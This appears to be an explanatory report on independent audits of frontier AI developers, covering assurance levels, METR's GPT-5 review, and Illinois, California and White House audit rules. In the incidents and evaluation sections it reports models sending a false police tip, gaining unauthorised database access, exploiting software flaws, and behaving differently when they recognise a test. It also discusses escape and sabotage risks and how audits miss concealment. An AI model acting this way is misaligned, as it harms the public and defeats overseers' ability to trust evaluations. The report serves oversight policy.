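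This argument also explains why voice might stop working. As in the model by Clark, Golder and Golder, protest has no influence on a government that does not need the protesters. Strikes and tax revolts exert pressure by withholding something a government or employer needs. People with nothing left to withhold could still vote and complain, but they would have less power to make anyone respond.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that institutions gradually lose the people who could contest an AI system's decisions, because they spend their money and experts on visible crises and treat human deliberation as a slow, expensive step to cut. Rebuilding that expertise would then mean diverting money from urgent work. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if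 people have formal ways to challenge decisions. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts based on how real institutions have declined. Sahoo proposes protected budgets for long-term work and a rule that people must deliberate on some important decisions themselves, even when this is slower.

One objection is that people would still have votes and property, and could use AI to protect their interests. An AI adviser could read a thousand-page budget and tell any citizen who loses from it. Governments with other sources of money also do not always neglect people. Norway earns huge sums from oil and remains a democracy with generous public services.

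Norway is imperfect evidence because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and still needs its people to work. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that an AI system loyal to each user would not be enough, since people can each make sensible choices that together leave everyone worse off. For example, every bank might be right to cut its analysts, yet the country would lose nearly everyone who can investigate fraud by hand. But a law could require all banks to keep some analysts, so that none lost business by doing so. The objection is therefore strongest if such laws pass early, while governments and companies still depend on people.

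## Outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI

A bank can plan for the failure of its AI supplier, but it cannot see how the supplier protects its models from theft or what the supplier's staff do with unreleased models. The companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier developers, decide most of what outsiders learn about this. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest of them to have an annual independent audit. Six companies have also promised the White House to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026.

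### Why an audit of one model is not an audit of a company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for wrongly extending a correct finding about one part of a company to the whole company. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a developer's public chatbot will not help anyone break into a computer, while the developer's staff might be using a stronger model without the safeguards.

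A system that passes an audit may still be unsafe. The developer may relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in conversation may still do harm when other software lets it carry out long chains of actions. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the computers that store the model's weights exposed, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's filters. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

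Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of computing use can expose an undisclosed large training run, and interviews can show whether staff follow the written procedure for approving a release. The auditor still has to test the models, or the audit could become the kind of ritual that Power described. Even this broad proposal leaves aside slow social changes such as the loss of human skills.

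### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with more access and time at each higher level. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; a few private documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Hidden systems; gaps between documents and practice | Already |
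| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the internal workings of the main systems; safety documents; staff from several departments | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; deliberate concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; decisions as the company makes them | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion | Perhaps early 2027 |
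| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections of buildings at short notice | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1 the auditor largely relies on the company's own statements for anything outside the tests. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's experiments and checks that customers get the same model. Neither level is likely to catch a company that sets out to deceive. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

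Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would have more work if companies followed the recommendations. But the levels also make it harder for an auditor to pass off three weeks of testing as a thorough investigation.

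### METR's review of GPT-5

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had let METR test the model before its release and read the reasoning it wrote out before answering. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about things METR could not see itself, including parts of the training.

METR estimated that GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes. It concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, by copying itself and escaping control, or by sabotaging its developer's work. The review did not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and its conclusion depended partly on OpenAI's answers being true. The review comes closest to AAL-1 on the scale above.

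OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's review before publication because it drew on confidential information. METR disclosed this condition, so readers can discount the review accordingly, but they cannot know what METR might have written without it. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

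In October 2025 METR published a different kind of review. It examined a report in which Anthropic had judged the risk of sabotage by its own models to be very low, and METR agreed with that conclusion. Someone reviewing a company's reasoning can find gaps in the argument that no test of the model would expose, but relies even more than a tester does on the evidence the company chooses to present.

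### Incidents that the companies disclosed

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The public learned of it on 9 October, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing and internal use. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune. An auditor who tested only Anthropic's public products would have had no record of the incident.

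Other incidents were more serious. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says public concern grew after "the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face", a company that hosts AI models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

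When a company reports no accidents, outsiders cannot tell whether it had none, failed to notice them or kept quiet. An auditor with access to internal records could find out more, but a random sample can miss rare problems. If an auditor checked a random 1,000 of a developer's million internal sessions and found nothing wrong, there could still be up to about 3,000 bad sessions, at 95% confidence. The auditor would therefore also need to search for suspicious sessions, such as those in which a model got around a restriction.

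### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Latham & Watkins, 2026). California and New York already had similar laws, but without the audit requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a national standard.

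The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, requires each developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover internal use of models, the security of unreleased weights and the company's governance, so the audit covers much more than a single model. The auditor must get all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and must report whether the company has "substantially complied" and how good its internal controls are.

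However, the developer writes the framework. An auditor can report that a company broke its promises, but the law does not require anyone to assess whether the promises were good enough. A "catastrophic risk" must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was far below that threshold. A company does not have to report the theft of a model's weights unless it leads to death or injury.

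The company has 30 days after it receives the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that might endanger security, but must describe and justify the cuts as far as it safely can. State officials can ask for the report, but the company may make the same redactions in their copy. This requirement is weaker than the European rule on credit scores, under which a company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to an authority or a court.

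### Auditors in California and Virginia

California's *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) requires a state agency to decide by 1 January 2028 what qualifies an auditor as an "independent verification organization". The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law does not require any developer to hire one of these auditors.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An early draft gave a developer a defence against injury claims if an approved organisation had certified its model. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but does not decide the case, which is sensible because a certificate can be wrong. The change to the definition of an audit is harder to defend. A later draft defined audits as checks of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. The final definition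 covers only the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could complete an audit without testing a model.

A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct these audits. People can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, which would let an auditor write a lenient report and apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

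Virginia has only ordered a study. The General Assembly asked its technology commission to consider a framework for these organisations and, if the commission favoured one, whether the state could license them. The report was due on 1 November 2026. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027, but the study does not oblige them to.

### The White House accord

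The White House announced its accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026, when the vice president presented it as an alternative to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon did not.

The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those that the companies and the government's AI task force agreed to on 3 December. By the end of December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

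The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*) and sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December for three weeks of tests on one model. The task force used stronger language about accidents in October, when it told companies to report them and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

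| | Illinois | California | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Nobody | Six companies, voluntarily |
| Scope | Whether the company follows the law and its own framework | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Not among the listed commitments |
| Deadline | Yearly from 2028 | Criteria for auditors by 2028, register by 2029 | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
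| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Auditors report yearly on their methods and funding | Not among the listed commitments |
| Sanction | Fines for the developer | Removal from the register for the auditor | None |

### Who pays the auditor

Illinois and California both let a developer pay its own auditor, provided the payment does not depend on the result. This condition prevents the crudest kind of bribery but not the conflict of interest found in audits of social media platforms. The Illinois text does not stop a developer from replacing its auditor after an unfavourable report, as X did.

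The Transparency Coalition answers that auditors have reputations to protect, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron. But the example better supports the other side, because Arthur Andersen approved the accounts despite having a strong reputation to lose, and it collapsed only after investors had lost their money.

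Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay the auditors at AAL-3 and above. They also want a body that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. Illinois could choose the auditors itself and add their cost to the fee that large developers already pay under the act.

### Too few auditors

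The accord gave the six companies four weeks to find auditors, and California's register will open a year after Illinois's audits begin. Most people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them work for the developers, have worked for them or may soon do so. One of the Carnegie report's 13 writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for California's emergency services office, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves give an idea of how small the field is, but they don't suggest that anyone wrote anything to please an employer.

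The shortage of auditors is a reason to start with less ambitious audits rather than wait, because few people will train for a profession that has no clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for parts of the work, such as security or biology. A good security auditor does not need to know how to train a language model. If auditing grows too fast, large accounting firms may fill the gap, as they did with platform audits, and check documents instead of models.

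### Secrets and delays

An auditor with full access would be an attractive target for spies. The weights of a frontier model may be worth billions of dollars, and a detailed description of its weaknesses would help attackers. An auditor who works for several developers could also carry secrets from one to another. Illinois lets companies require auditors to work on company premises and bar them from copying documents or taking notes. Companies considering a merger already use similar precautions, including "clean teams" who see confidential data but take no part in related business decisions.

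Software can also protect each side's secrets from the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that runs an evaluation inside secure hardware, so that the auditor does not see the model and the developer does not see the test. So far they have used it only on small models that no customer relies on. If auditors are banned from taking notes, they have no record of the evidence and cannot easily defend a conclusion that the company disputes. The company could keep the notes in a sealed file on its premises, for a court or regulator to open if needed.

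Developers may also fear that an audit will delay a release while a competitor goes ahead. This objection is weak against the Illinois law, which lets a company release a model at any time and have its yearly audit months later. But the public may then use a model for most of a year before an auditor looks at how the company approved it.

### Conclusions that expire

Suppose a developer changes its system every two weeks, and each change has a 5% chance of making the auditor's conclusion wrong. The chance that the conclusion still holds after *n* changes is:

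0.95ⁿ

The chance that an audit report is still accurate is about 74% after three months, or six changes. After a year, or 26 changes, it is 26%, so the old report is more likely to mislead customers than to inform them. More frequent full audits would be expensive and would mostly repeat earlier checks.

Brundage and colleagues propose checking things that change quickly more often than things that change slowly. Auditors would periodically examine a company's governance in depth, carry out a shorter review after a major release or accident, and use software to watch for changes in the model's behaviour. They would list the facts each conclusion depended on, and the conclusion would lapse when one of those facts changed. A cryptographic fingerprint of the audited model could show when the developer replaced it, but not whether the replacement was worse.

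### After a bad audit

In Illinois, the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework or fails to have an audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and about what Brundage and colleagues estimate an AAL-2 audit would cost. A developer that skipped the audit might pay no more the first time than one that had it done properly, although the attorney general could add penalties for related violations. A company that fails an audit can also lower its standards, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

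The Illinois text, the accord and California's laws include no power to suspend a model because of a bad audit. Governments can still act quickly, as the US government did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. A rule that said which audit findings justify a suspension, and let the company appeal, would be more predictable for developers and their customers than such an order.

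Customers can leave if they have an alternative and learn of the problem in time. A large customer could write the audit into its contract, with the right to see the full findings and to end the contract if the auditor reports a serious failure. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy. They also want insurers to cover AI risks explicitly, which would give insurers a reason to charge badly run companies more. Shareholders can sell if they find a buyer, but the new owner may care less about safety, and the company loses no money unless it needs to raise more capital.

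Departing customers are a weak safeguard against accidents that mainly hurt other people. Suppose a developer has 1,000 business customers, switching would cost each of them $20,000, and an audit finds a 5% chance that the model will cause $1 billion of harm to the public. The expected harm is $50 million, and switching all the customers would cost only $20 million. But if each customer expects to lose $5,000 from such an accident, none has a financial reason to leave.

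Even if they all left, the developer could keep using the model internally, which is where Anthropic's staff found some of the unintended actions of 2026. If the developer had published the weights for anyone to download, neither it nor the state could recall the copies.
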